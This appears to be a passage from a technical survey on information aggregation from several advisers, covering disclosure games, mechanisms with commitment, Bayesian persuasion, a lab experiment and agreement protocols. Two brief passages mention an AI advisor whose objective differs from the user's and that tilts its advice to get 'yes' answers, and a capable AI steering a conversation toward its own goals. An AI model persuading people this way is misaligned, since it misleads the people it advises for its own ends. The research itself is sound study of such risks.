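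When all informed senders have the same piece of evidence, how much each reveals depends on whether they are allies or opponents, even if messages are free. Kartik and colleagues show that two allies each reveal more than they would alone, because if they conceal bad news, the receiver finds silence from both more suspicious than silence from one. Two opponents each reveal less than they would alone. When neither speaks, the receiver suspects that each may be hiding evidence that favors the other, so silence hurts each of them less. As a result, some receivers would prefer to hear either opponent alone. This reverses the cheap-talk result for perfectly informed experts, in which a second opinion helps only if the experts are on opposite sides.

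Senders may also decide how much evidence to collect. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, show that when experts can hide what they find, one expert's research reduces another's incentive to do research, even if they are on opposite sides. An expert who skips an investigation that would have helped him can expect other people's evidence to make up some of the difference. Xu and Suen (2012), in *Investment in Concealable Information*, find that a second potential source of conditionally independent evidence makes a sender less inclined to conceal what he has. In their model, making concealment easier can also lead to more disclosure, because a sender who can hide bad results is more willing to look for good ones, and the receiver then becomes more suspicious of silence. Relying on overlap to discipline advisers can therefore be a mistake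 if it leaves them with less to report.

### When the receiver commits to a rule

So far the receiver has acted on whatever she believed after hearing the reports. Suppose she can instead commit in advance to a rule that rewards advisers for agreeing with each other. Each adviser's small influence, which removed the deterrent to lying in cheap talk, now helps her. An adviser who can hardly change the decision gains little from lying, so a small reward is enough to keep him honest.

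*Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility* (McLean and Postlewaite, 1999) makes this idea precise by defining a sender's *informational size*. It is the smallest number ε such that, whatever he has seen and whatever he might report instead, he thinks the chance of shifting the pooled estimate by more than ε is at most ε. The shift is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the states, so for a yes-or-no event it is twice the change in the event's probability. Size ranges from 0 to 1. With three forecasters, each has a size of about 0.02 if they are right 99% of the time and 0.37 if they are right 80% of the time. Someone who holds one of two XOR bits has the maximum size of 1. The more accurate forecasters have a smaller size because the others already know almost everything each one knows.

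McLean and Postlewaite illustrate this with three sellers, each with one item to sell. An item is worth 20 to its seller and 23 to buyers in the good state, and 4 and 7 in the bad state. The states are equally likely. Only the sellers have signals about the state, and they all want buyers to think it is good. A rule therefore sets the price based on the majority report and slightly penalizes any seller who disagrees with the majority.

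| Majority reports | Payment to a seller who agrees | Payment to a seller who disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Good state | 22 | 21 |
| Bad state | 6 | 5 |

A seller whose signal is right with probability a has seen "bad". Falsely reporting "good" gains him 16 if the other two disagree with each other, because his report then decides the majority. He loses 1 if both say "bad" and gains 1 if both say "good". His expected gain from lying is 36a(1 − a) − 1, so he is honest if his signal is at least 97.1% accurate. At 99%, lying lowers his expected payoff by 0.64. At 90%, lying raises it by 2.24, and the rule would need a much larger penalty to keep him honest.

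The penalty works because a seller who has seen "bad" expects the others to have seen it too. If he could infer nothing about their signals from his own, he couldn't predict which report would match the majority. McLean and Postlewaite therefore require that different signals lead to sufficiently different beliefs about the state. If the senders' informational sizes and the uncertainty left after pooling are both small enough relative to these differences in beliefs, a rule exists under which honesty is an equilibrium and the outcome is nearly efficient. Senders are small, for example, when their information is nearly redundant or when there are many of them with independent errors. McLean and Postlewaite also extend the result to some cases in which substantial uncertainty remains. If everyone sees the same signal and it leaves a 30% chance of error, they all have size 0 and the rule can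 make them honest, but their shared conclusion is still wrong 30% of the time.

The pharmacist may not be allowed to pay her advisers. Gerardi and colleagues show that a receiver can instead reward them with occasional control over the decision. In their example, an army commander must decide whether to attack, and his field officers, who know more about the enemy, may want to avoid battle whatever its strength. The commander announces the following rule:

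1. Each officer reports whether the enemy is strong or weak and what he would like the commander to do.
2. With probability 1 − ε, the commander follows the majority's assessment. He attacks if most officers say "weak" and holds back if most say "strong".
3. With probability ε, he picks one officer at random. If that officer's assessment matches the majority's, the commander does what the officer wants. If it doesn't, he chooses an action at random.

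How large does ε have to be? Suppose there are n officers, where n is odd, and both enemy strengths are equally likely. Each officer is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, and every officer always prefers not to attack. An officer who sees "weak" gains by reporting "strong" only if the others are evenly split. Let π be the probability of this, T the chance that an honest report matches the majority, and L the chance that a false one does. If the officer values getting his way at 1, he is honest when

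(1 − ε) × π ≤ (ε/n) × ½ × (T − L)

The left side is what he expects to gain by changing the decision. The right side is what he expects to lose if the commander picks him.

| Officers | Chance that one report decides the majority | Smallest ε that keeps officers honest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 84% |
| 11 | 2.6% | 50% |
| 21 | 0.20% | 12% |
| 31 | 0.018% | 1.8% |

Adding officers reduces the chance that the commander will pick any particular one, but it reduces that officer's influence much faster. Making the officers more accurate has a similar effect. With three officers, ε falls to 11% if each is right 99% of the time and to 1.2% if each is right 99.9% of the time. Gerardi and colleagues prove both results in more general settings. The commander can get as close as he likes to the decision rule he would use if he saw every signal, provided he has either at least three sufficiently accurate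 officers or enough less accurate ones.

The commander needs to know only how many officers there are and how accurate the least accurate one is. He does not need to know in advance what the officers want, because he asks them and the rule gives them a reason to answer honestly. If he is unsure how accurate the least accurate officer is, he can choose a larger ε, but he will then make a worse decision more often.

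But the commander has to keep his promise. Once the reports are in, he would always rather follow the majority, and if the officers expect that, the reward disappears. He needs a random device that they trust and a way to bind himself to its result. For the pharmacist, the rule would sometimes mean stocking a drug that her advisers had just convinced her didn't work. Few hospitals would accept that, even at a probability of 1.8%. Payments for agreement avoid this problem, but they must be large enough to matter to advisers who may have a large stake in the decision.

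A dishonest equilibrium also exists alongside the honest one. If all the officers report "strong" whatever they see, each report matches the majority, and the commander never attacks. Gerardi and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can have untruthful equilibria, although small groups of experts can't manipulate it. The risk of an untruthful equilibrium is greatest when the advisers all want the same thing, because they can then get it without any of them standing out.

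## If senders commit in advance to what they will reveal

A sender can also commit in advance to what he will reveal. If the drug's manufacturer publicly registers a trial's design before running it and then has to publish the result, he can choose only the design. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) asked when such a sender can gain by changing a receiver's decision, even though she knows how he has tilted the evidence.

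### One sender

Their best-known example is a criminal trial. A judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and she will convict if that chance reaches 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction either way. He doesn't know whether the defendant is guilty, but he chooses how to investigate, and the judge sees both his method and its result.

With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. It points to guilt for 60% of defendants (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6), and half of them are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts them all and reaches the right verdict in 70% of all cases. She would have been right just as often by acquitting everyone, so the investigation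 benefits only the prosecutor.

This reasoning works for other decisions too. Let v(p) be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver's belief is p. In the prosecutor example, v(p) is 0 when p is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. By revealing more, the sender can replace a belief p with any distribution of beliefs that averages p. The most he can earn this way is V(p), where V is the lowest concave function that never falls below v. For the prosecutor, V rises in a straight line from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 0.5, so V(0.3) = 0.6. A sender can gain by revealing more exactly when V(p) is greater than v(p).

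A lone sender may leave the receiver little better off. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, consider an AI system advising a person who answers several yes-or-no questions. She wants to answer correctly, but the system's objective is to get as many "yes" answers as possible. If the questions are unrelated, the system's best policy leaves her no more accurate than she would be without its advice. If they are related, her accuracy may improve, but by at most half the gap between her original accuracy and a perfect score.

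These models require less commitment than they appear to. Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcomes are the same if the sender publicly chooses how much to find out, sees the result in private, and then reveals as much as he likes in verifiable messages. The receiver knows how much the sender chose to find out, so she becomes suspicious if he stays silent.

### Two senders who can investigate the same facts

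In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) let several senders choose their investigations at the same time. None has private information at the start. Each can choose any investigation, including one whose errors are correlated with the others' in any way. The receiver sees everything they produce.

Suppose the prosecutor commissions a conclusive investigation. The defense lawyer can't remove anything from it, so her own choice no longer affects the verdict, and she may as well commission a conclusive investigation too. The prosecutor is then in the same position, so full disclosure by both is an equilibrium, whatever they want. This holds even for two prosecutors, who would both prefer the biased investigation. Gentzkow and Kamenica concede that this is a "seemingly unappealing prediction".

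The game with two prosecutors has other equilibria. If both commission the same biased investigation, the judge convicts 60% of defendants, and neither prosecutor gains by adding evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica find all the equilibria by checking each belief the receiver might end up with. An outcome is an equilibrium if and only if V(p) = v(p) for every sender at each of those beliefs, because then no sender wants to reveal more and none can reveal less.

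A prosecutor is content to stop commissioning evidence when the judge's belief in guilt is 0% or anywhere from 50% up. A defense lawyer who always wants an acquittal is content to stop at any belief below 50%, or at 100%. Only 0% and 100% satisfy both, so when they compete the judge always learns the truth. At 30%, for example, the prosecutor would commission more evidence, and at 50% the defense lawyer would.

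The two lawyers may also share an interest in secrecy. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, the defendant is a confessed terrorist, and the only question is whether interrogators obtained the confession legally. Neither lawyer wants a terrorist organization to learn about interrogation methods, because it could adjust its training. The table includes a case in which the lawyers give this concern a moderate weight of 16. The concern begins to matter at a weight of 4 and prevents all disclosure above 25.

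| Senders | Beliefs at which the judge may end up | How often the judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| One prosecutor | 0 or 50% | 70% |
| Two prosecutors | 0, or anything from 50% to 100% | 70% to 100% |
| Prosecutor and defense lawyer | 0 or 100% | 100% |
| The same two lawyers, with a shared reason for secrecy | 0 to 25%, or 75% to 100% | 75% to 100% |

Both lawyers have access to the same facts in the last two rows, so the difference comes entirely from what they want.

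Gentzkow and Kamenica also compare competition with collusion, in which the senders jointly choose what to reveal. They assume that, whatever the others do, each sender can bring about any outcome more informative than what the others reveal. Then, if one of the two outcomes contains all the information in the other, competition reveals at least as much as collusion. If the senders as a group gained by revealing more, at least one of them would gain, and that sender could reveal the extra information alone.

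Some outcomes can't be ranked in this way, and competition may then hurt the receiver. In an example from the same paper, the receiver guesses two independent facts, one of which matters 100 times as much to her as the other. Two senders with identical interests want her to get the important fact right and to stay noncommittal about the minor one. A single sender would reveal the important fact, giving her a payoff of about 1.01. With two senders, both revealing only the minor fact is also an equilibrium. Once one sender reveals the minor fact, she will no longer stay noncommittal about it, so the other gains nothing by telling her anything else. Her payoff falls to 0.51, and both senders are also worse off.

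### Conditions that rule out partial disclosure

Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, drop the assumption that senders can correlate their investigations. Each sender commissions a report whose errors are independent of the others' given the state, and one sender's gain is always another's loss. If the state has two possible values, every equilibrium reveals it, unless the senders don't care what the receiver learns.

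The courtroom example illustrates their argument. Either lawyer can guarantee a conviction rate of exactly 30% by revealing everything, so neither will accept a worse result. Suppose the defense lawyer's report leaves some doubt, and its most favorable possible result, short of proof of innocence, would lower the judge's belief in guilt from 30% to 10%. The prosecutor can respond with a report that would by itself raise her belief to 80%. Together, the two reports leave it at 51%, and she convicts. If the prosecutor's report points to guilt for every guilty defendant and about one in nine innocent ones, the judge convicts all of the guilty and some of the innocent. The conviction rate is then above 30%, so the defense lawyer would have done better to reveal everything.

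When there are more than two possible states, Ravindran and Cui show that the receiver generally learns enough to choose her best action, though not always the state itself. In their example, an oil lobbyist and an environmental lobbyist commission reports for a politician who would pass a strong climate law if the threat is medium or high. She always learns whether the threat is low, but may not learn which of the other two levels it is. Collina and colleagues, who extend the persuasion model to conversations with AI systems, point out that revealing every state requires each state to have a different best action, which is impossible if there are more states than actions.

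If the receiver has only two options, and the senders care only about which one she picks, the requirement of opposed interests is met as long as two senders disagree. For the pharmacist, one adviser who always wants her to stock the drug and another who never does would be enough. Interests that are nearly opposed typically lead to nearly full disclosure. Ravindran and Cui conclude that a receiver who can add one expert to those she already has should pick the one who disagrees most with the rest.

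A receiver may also do well by listening to only one sender. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) models senders who announce how they will report and a receiver who picks which one to hear. Suppose a policy is equally likely to be harmful or beneficial, and two experts both know which it is. Each expert has a 90% chance of being biased, meaning he wants the policy adopted even if it is harmful. Otherwise, he wants what the policymaker wants.

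| Arrangement | How often the policymaker is right |
|---|---|
| One expert | 55% |
| Two experts, and she hears both | as low as 60% |
| Two experts, and she picks one to hear | 100% |

In the middle row, a biased expert always recommends the policy, and the decision maker avoids a harmful one only if the other expert happens to be unbiased. In the last row, the experts compete to be heard. If the expert she would pick leaves her in doubt, his rival can copy his reporting plan and add a little more information, but only for cases in which the rival would agree with her. She would then prefer the rival, who would also gain. This continues until one expert offers her all the information she needs.

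The result holds however small the chance that an expert shares her interests, but it fails if both experts are certain to be biased, because both can then keep recommending the policy. She also has to decline the second report, which may be hard to justify to anyone who hasn't seen the proof. And the experts may not want to commit. In another example from Gradwohl and colleagues, competing experts earn 0.4 each if they commit, but could earn 0.5 each if neither could commit and both said nothing useful.

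### When no sender has all the information

In all these results, any one sender can tell the receiver everything she needs. If that is not true, a second sender may help less. Gradwohl and colleagues cite work by Fei Li and Peter Norman showing that Gentzkow and Kamenica's conclusion about adding senders can fail if any of its assumptions is dropped, such as that senders move at the same time, do not randomize, and can correlate their reports freely.

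We can build such a case with the 80% forecasters. Suppose the receiver guesses whether the event will occur, and says "no" if the odds are even. A sender who wants her to say "yes" controls one forecaster, and must decide in advance whether to publish that forecast. If he is the only sender, he publishes it, and she is right 80% of the time. Now add a sender who wants her to say "no" and controls the other forecaster. The table shows how often she says "yes".

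| | Second sender publishes | Second sender doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First sender publishes | 34% | 50% |
| First sender doesn't | 50% | 0% |

The first sender wants to publish only if the second doesn't, while the second wants to publish only if the first does. In equilibrium, each randomizes and publishes about 76% of the time. About 6% of the time, neither publishes. The receiver's accuracy falls to 78%, so the extra sender makes her slightly worse off, even though the senders' interests are directly opposed and their signals are substitutes for her decision. Ravindran and Cui also find that competition can reduce information if senders have very few reports to choose from. A version of their result holds if each sender has only one kind of test but can repeat it as often as he likes, as a manufacturer can by enlarging a trial.

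*Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020) studies senders who can each disclose only the quality of their own proposal, as when several manufacturers offer the pharmacist different drugs and she will buy one. Nobody else can reveal what a manufacturer hides about his own drug, so the pressure to disclose comes from the risk of losing the sale. In the model's only symmetric equilibrium, each sender discloses more as the number of competitors rises, but discloses everything only in the limit of infinitely many senders. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) describes a related result by Boleslavsky and Cotton, in which two senders disclose more if the receiver can accept only one project than if she can accept both.

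When the state is the XOR of two bits and each of two senders controls what is revealed about one bit, either sender can keep the receiver from learning anything about the state. If their reports move her beliefs about the bits by α and β away from one half, her belief about the state moves by 2αβ, which is zero if either sender reveals nothing. If she says "1" whenever she is undecided, a sender who wants that answer can get it by staying silent, whatever his opponent reveals. This doesn't contradict Ravindran and Cui, because their proof depends on each sender being able to reveal the state on his own.

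How much a sender can block depends on the share of the value that is lost without him. The limit on withholding under weak substitutes measures this share. The shares below are for a receiver who states a probability and whose loss is the squared error.

| What the two senders know | Share of the value that one can block if the other reveals everything | Share that one can deliver if the other reveals nothing |
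|---|---|---|
| The same signal | 0% | 100% |
| Independent 80% forecasts | 32% | 68% |
| One XOR bit each | 100% | 0% |

The conditions in the persuasion papers concern which signals the senders can choose and what the senders want. The papers mostly do not assume that information is substitutable. Even senders with identical knowledge can produce reports that are complements. If both know a binary state, one can publish a random bit and the other can publish whether that bit matches the state, so the receiver needs both reports to learn the state. Gentzkow and Kamenica's model allows such reports. Overlapping knowledge therefore lets a willing sender disclose without the others' cooperation, but it doesn't make any sender willing to disclose.

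Recent work has moved toward models in which information is divided among the senders. In *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026), senders privately observe different components of the state, and the receiver also makes a commitment.

### Competing persuaders in the laboratory

Wu and Ye tested the courtroom prediction with 197 students in *Competition in Persuasion* (2021). A computer drew a ball from a box of three red and seven blue, and a receiver earned money for guessing its color. A sender who wanted her to guess red chose one of three detectors. The full detector always reported the true color, the partial detector was always right about red balls but reported a fifth of blue balls as red, and the third reported nothing. In a second treatment, another sender, who wanted her to guess blue, saw the first sender's detector and its result, then chose his own.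 His partial detector was biased toward blue. Each group played 30 rounds.

In theory, a sender should choose the partial detector when alone but the full one when facing an opponent, because the opponent can otherwise use a biased detector to cancel the sender's report.

| | One sender | Two opposed senders |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy possible with the information revealed | 87.9% | 95.6% |
| Accuracy the theory predicts | 86% | 100% |
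| Receivers' actual accuracy | 86% | 93% |
| First senders choosing the partial detector | 66% | about 48% |

Competition clearly helped the receivers, but it changed the first sender's behavior much less than the theory predicts. The partial detector remained the most popular choice. Wu and Ye attribute only 27% of the added information to the first sender's more honest reports and 73% to the second report itself. First senders had little reason to change because they earned about as much with the partial detector as with the full one. Their opponents often failed to punish a biased report. After a "red" from the partial detector, only 56% of them chose the detector that would have countered it best, and 14% revealed nothing.

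The experiment's choices were far simpler than most real ones. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain and colleagues, 2024) proves that finding an equilibrium among competing senders is *PPAD-hard*, even with two senders and two states. This makes it at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game, a problem with no known efficient method. According to Yachbes and Tardos, the same paper shows that even finding one sender's best reply to the others is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP.

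These are worst-case results, and the proof about equilibria uses an odd receiver, who is indifferent among all her actions and chooses according to which pair of messages she gets, not what they tell her about the state. If she acts only on her beliefs, and each sender can reveal the state, full disclosure by everyone is an equilibrium that takes no computation to find. The difficulty of finding a best reply is more troubling for the theory. Ravindran and Cui's argument that opposed senders can't stop at partial disclosure depends on one of them finding a different report that would serve him better. If he can't, the receiver may stay only partly informed.

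## Pooling information through conversation: when agreement means accuracy

Advisers with no reason to distort what they know can still leave a listener badly informed, because people who know a lot rarely have time to share all of it. Frongillo and colleagues imagine two honest economists who want to predict next year's unemployment rate. One is an expert on historical trends and the other on current monetary policy. Telling each other everything they know would take years, so they take turns stating their estimates. The question is whether, if they end up agreeing, their estimate is as accurate as the one they would have reached by sharing everything.

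### How honest people come to agree

In 1976, Aumann proved that if two Bayesians share a prior and their estimates are common knowledge (both know them, both know that both know them, and so on), the estimates must be equal. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that if two such people keep stating their estimates in turn, they will agree after finitely many steps, provided the number of possible states is finite. Aaronson then bounded the number of steps needed to reach approximate agreement.

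The limit is easiest to see by following an imaginary onlooker, who shares the prior and hears the whole conversation but has no signal. When Alice states her estimate, the onlooker adopts it, because Alice knows everything the onlooker knows and more. When Bob replies, the onlooker switches to his estimate for the same reason. Each switch lowers the onlooker's expected squared error by the average squared gap between the old estimate and the new one. For a probability, that error starts at 0.25 or less and cannot fall below zero, so

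sum of the average squared gaps ≤ 0.25

At some point within the first 100 statements, the average squared gap must therefore be at most 0.0025, which corresponds to a typical gap of 5 percentage points. Alice and Bob can work out from the prior when that point will come, and stop there. This limit doesn't depend on how much they know, so 100 statements are enough whether an economist has ten data points or a million.

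Exact estimates may have many digits, so Aaronson also designed a protocol with three possible messages. Each speaker says "high", "low" or "medium", depending on how her estimate compares with the onlooker's. The number of messages the speakers exchange again depends only on how closely they want to agree.

### Agreeing on the wrong number

With the XOR bits, Alice and Bob immediately agree on 50%. The average squared distance between their estimate and the pooled one is 0.25, the largest possible.

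Exact XOR is a special case, because if a bit shifts its holder's estimate even slightly, announcing that estimate reveals the bit. With the near-XOR bits from the prediction market, every estimate lies between 45% and 55% before anyone speaks, so Alice and Bob nearly agree. But if Alice says "55%", Bob knows that her bit is 1, and his estimate moves to 90% or 20%, depending on his own bit. Aaronson warned that two people can nearly agree for a long time and then disagree sharply.

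Most people do not state probabilities that precisely. If Alice and Bob round to the nearest quarter, both say 50%, and the conversation ends there, as it does with exact XOR.

### The theorem

Frongillo and colleagues measure agreement and accuracy as follows. Let a and b be Alice's and Bob's estimates when they stop talking, and let p be the pooled estimate. They *ε-agree* if

¼ × E[(a − b)²] ≤ ε

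The factor of ¼ makes this the average squared distance from each estimate to the midpoint between them. Alice's inaccuracy is E[(p − a)²], and Bob's is E[(p − b)²]. The theorem covers any conversation that ends in ε-agreement. If the signals are rectangle substitutes, so that weak substitutes holds however much the conversation has already revealed, then both inaccuracies are at most

10 × ε^(1/3)

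As the gap between Alice's and Bob's estimates shrinks to zero, so does their distance from the pooled estimate. People who have come close to agreement will therefore also stay fairly close if they keep talking, which rules out the sudden split Aaronson described.

The cube root makes this a weak guarantee in practice. Inaccuracy cannot exceed 0.25, so the theorem's bound is informative only when the typical gap between Alice and Bob is under 0.8 percentage points. The theorem guarantees that they are typically within 5 points of the pooled estimate only if they agree to within about a thousandth of a point.

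### Why it holds

The proof shows that Bob's estimate is close to the pooled one, and the same argument works for Alice. Let g be the average squared gap between their two estimates.

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into N cells, each at most 2/N wide. Choose the boundaries so that they rarely fall between Alice's estimate and Bob's. A random boundary is unlikely to fall in a small gap, so some choice puts the two estimates in different cells with a probability of at most N√g.
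2. Imagine telling Bob which cell contains Alice's estimate. It is nearly always the cell that contains his own, so he could have guessed. The average squared change in his estimate is at most 2N√g.
3. Now tell him Alice's whole signal, which takes him to the pooled estimate. Under rectangle substitutes, this moves him no further, on average, than it would move an onlooker who knew only Alice's cell. The onlooker's estimate is already in the same cell as Alice's, so the average squared change is at most (2/N)².

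Together, these steps give

E[(p − b)²] ≤ 4/N² + 2N√g

Narrow cells leave less to learn in step 3 but make Alice's cell harder to guess in step 2. The best balance is roughly N = g^(−1/6), which makes the total 6g^(1/3). Since g is at most 4ε, this is less than 10ε^(1/3).

With the XOR bits, the proof fails at step 3. Both estimates are always in the same cell, and an onlooker would learn nothing about the state from Alice's bit, but Bob would learn the state exactly. If the substitutes inequality can fail by up to δ, as it does by 0.09 for the coin and bits, the limit on inaccuracy increases by δ.

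### What the condition asks of a stated estimate

The inequality in step 3 also gives much stronger guarantees than the theorem's. Applied to the end of a conversation, it implies that Bob's estimate is, on average, at least as close to the pooled estimate as Alice's is to the onlooker's. If Alice has just stated her exact estimate, the onlooker has adopted it, so the distance between their estimates is zero and Bob's must already equal the pooled estimate. Under rectangle substitutes, one exact statement and one reply are therefore enough for both Alice and Bob to reach the pooled estimate.

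Rounding does little harm. Frongillo and colleagues show that if Alice and Bob each state their initial estimate to the nearest 5 points, both typically end up within 5 points of the pooled estimate. Their main theorem is still useful because it covers conversations that nobody designed, in which people talk loosely until they notice that they agree.

A listener like the pharmacist, who has no signal of her own, is in the onlooker's position. She should care more about whether each adviser agrees with what she would conclude from the conversation than about whether the advisers agree with each other. If the average squared distance between their estimates and hers is ε, each adviser's inaccuracy is at most 2ε, a bound that involves no cube root.

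These guarantees are strong because the condition is demanding. Alice's estimate must contain everything in her signal that could matter to Bob, so if two of her possible signals lead to the same estimate, they must also have the same effect when combined with anything Bob might know.

Ordinary evidence can fail this test. Suppose the advisers want to estimate the share of patients who benefit from a drug, and every share is equally likely at first. Alice may have treated two patients, both of whom benefited, or six, of whom five did. Either way, her estimate is 75%. Bob has treated one patient, who didn't benefit. The pooled estimate is 60% if Alice treated two patients and 67% if she treated six, but Bob can't tell from her estimate how many she treated.

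But further conversation still produces the pooled estimate. If Alice was equally likely to have two patients or six, Bob replies "62%". This tells her that his patient didn't benefit, and she answers with the pooled estimate, 60% or 67% depending on how many patients she had. Rectangle substitutes is therefore sufficient but not necessary for pooling. When it fails, people may only need to keep talking, or to say how much evidence they have as well as what they conclude.

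### Other measures of error

Under squared error, some serious disagreements look trivial. In an example from Frongillo and colleagues, one person puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at one in ten billion. The squared difference is 0.0001. Under the logarithmic score, however, if 1% is right, the second person's expected loss is 0.25 bits, a quarter of the most anyone could learn about a yes-or-no question.

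They extend both Aaronson's protocol and their own theorem to nearly all Bregman divergences, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence that goes with the logarithmic score. Agreement now means that both estimates are close, on the chosen measure, to the midpoint between them. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the limit on inaccuracy is a constant times

ε^(1/3) × (log 1/ε)^(2/3)

which shrinks only slightly more slowly than before. The signals must be rectangle substitutes under the same measure. For the 80% forecasters with a 90% prior, only the logarithmic version of the theorem therefore applies.

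### More than two people

Kong and Schoenebeck independently proved a similar result for any number of people, with a much shorter argument. They assume that the signals are conditionally independent given the outcome, and they measure everything in bits. Let H be the conversation so far, W the outcome and Xᵢ the signal of person i. The group is in near-consensus if nobody's signal, taken alone, has much left to add:

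I(Xᵢ; W | H) ≤ ε for every i

The information that the group has not yet pooled is then at most nε, where n is the number of people.

The proof has two steps. First, each statement reveals something only about the speaker's own signal, so the signals remain conditionally independent throughout the conversation. Second, conditionally independent signals together never add more than the sum of what each would add alone. The result covers every conversation in which people take turns speaking, even if their statements are vague.

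If people state exact probabilities, one round pools all their information. Suppose three 80% forecasters see "yes", "yes" and "no". The odds start at 1 to 1. Each "yes" multiplies them by 4 and each "no" divides them by 4, so the forecasters, speaking in turn, say "80%", "94%" and "80%". The last number is the pooled estimate, and everyone can adopt it.

The factor n matters when people speak less precisely. Suppose 1,001 forecasters are predicting an event with even odds, and each is right 52% of the time, with independent errors. Each signal carries only 0.0012 bits, so the group is in near-consensus before anyone speaks. A majority vote among them would be right about 90% of the time, but if they round their forecasts to the nearest 5%, they all say 50%, and a listener might conclude that nobody knows anything. The limit of nε allows for this, because 1,001 × 0.0012 is about 1.2 bits,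 more than the one bit needed to settle the question.

### Learning to agree without a shared prior

All these results assume that the parties share a correct prior and can calculate exactly what each statement implies. A doctor and a diagnostic program do neither. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, drop both assumptions and use past cases with known outcomes instead. Alice might have the physicians' notes and Bob the CT scans, and neither can read the other's data. They train as follows:

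1. Bob fits a prediction rule to his own data and sends Alice its predictions, rounded to the nearest 1/m.
2. Alice sorts the cases into groups by Bob's prediction. Within each group, she fits a new rule to her own data. If it reduces the squared error by more than 1/m², she uses it. Otherwise she adopts Bob's number.
3. Bob does the same with Alice's new predictions, and they continue until the predictions stop changing, which takes at most m² rounds.

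When a new case arrives, they repeat the conversation using the rules they saved.

When training ends, neither Alice nor Bob has a rule that would do noticeably better than predicting 30% every time on the cases that received that prediction, and the same holds for every other prediction. But a rule that used both sets of data might still do better, as it would with XOR. Collina and colleagues therefore add a *weak-learning condition*. In any population of cases, if some joint rule beats the best constant prediction by γ, then some rule that uses only Alice's data or only Bob's must beat it by at least w(γ), which is positive but may be much smaller than γ. If a joint rule could improve on 30%, Alice or Bob could too, and training would not have stopped. The final predictions are therefore nearly as accurate as the best joint rule.

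The condition holds if each joint rule is the sum of a part that uses only Alice's data and a part that uses only Bob's, and the parts are bounded and can be scaled down. Linear rules have this additive form. If the sum is correlated with the outcome, at least one of the parts must be too. For such rules, w(γ) is γ²/(16C²), where C bounds the size of each part.

Collina and colleagues also define a version of information substitutes for sets of rules. If it holds, one party alone can achieve at least half of the joint improvement. Weak learning requires only that one party alone can achieve some of the improvement, so it also covers certain complements.

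For example, suppose one adviser knows a company's distorted sales figures and the other knows the size of the accounting error. True sales and the error are independent, have the same variance and are both zero on average. Sales are 10 and the error is −4, so the figures show 6. The adviser with the figures says "3", because on average half of any deviation is error. The adviser who knows the error has no information about sales, so she says "0". But when she hears "3", she works out that the figures show 6, subtracts the error of −4 and says "10".

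No formula for combining their initial estimates could have done this, because hers is 0 whatever the error is. Collina and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that a back-and-forth exchange can be necessary even when the best rules are all linear. Averaging the first answers of several experts or programs can therefore lose information that a second round would recover.

In another version, the parties learn as they go, and the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the cases. The parties can also limit their messages to the action they recommend, such as whether to stock the drug. All versions assume that both parties follow the protocol honestly. Collina and colleagues note that a capable AI system might instead steer the conversation toward its own goals. They leave this problem and tests on real data to future work.

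### The best linear rule, and why it can be useless

Collina and colleagues also apply their result to Bayesians with a shared prior. No rule based on a Bayesian's own data can improve on her estimate on average, so the argument about groups of cases works even for a single conversation. Whatever the prior, the expected squared error after K rounds is at most that of the best linear rule on both parties' data with coefficients of limited size, plus a margin proportional to K^(−1/6). Halving this margin therefore takes 64 times as many rounds.

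This result doesn't require the substitutes condition, so it also covers XOR, where conversation achieves nothing. It holds there because linear rules achieve nothing either. Each bit is uncorrelated with the XOR, so the best linear rule ignores both bits and always predicts 50%. The table compares the average squared error in this case with three others, assuming that Alice and Bob state exact estimates.

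| Example | Neither signal | Best linear rule on both signals | Pooled estimate | After honest conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% forecasters | 0.250 | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| At least one of two fair bits is 1 | 0.188 | 0.063 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-XOR bits | 0.250 | 0.247 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| XOR bits | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |

For the forecasters, the best linear rule is the pooled estimate, so the guarantee is as strong as possible. In the middle two rows, conversation does better than the guarantee. With the XOR bits, the guarantee holds exactly but is useless.

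A richer set of joint rules would raise the standard. If A and B are the bits, A + B − 2AB predicts their XOR perfectly. But once the joint rules include the product AB, the weak-learning condition fails, because one bit alone can't improve on 50%. Collina and colleagues prove that whenever the condition fails, there are cases in which neither party alone can improve on a constant prediction, although a joint rule could.

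### What nobody in the conversation knows

Frongillo and colleagues sometimes call the pooled estimate "the truth", because the parties can't hope to do better. It may be far from the actual state. If Y is the state and a is Alice's final estimate, her expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(a − Y)²] = E[(a − p)²] + E[(p − Y)²]

Conversation can reduce only the first part. The second part depends on what the group as a whole doesn't know, and it stays the same however long they talk.

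When two advisers have exactly the same information, their agreement is a perfect guide to the pooled estimate, but only because neither has anything to add. Suppose both have read the same trial report, which is right 80% of the time. They agree at once, but their average squared error is still 0.16. Two advisers with independent signals that are each right 80% of the time can reduce theirs to 0.118 by talking.

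The pharmacist may be able to tell these cases apart by how the estimates change. If Bayesian advisers have independent evidence that points the same way, the first says "80%" and the second says "94%". If they have read the same report, and know it, both say "80%". Hearing the same number twice is therefore confirmation only if the second adviser gave his estimate without taking the first into account.

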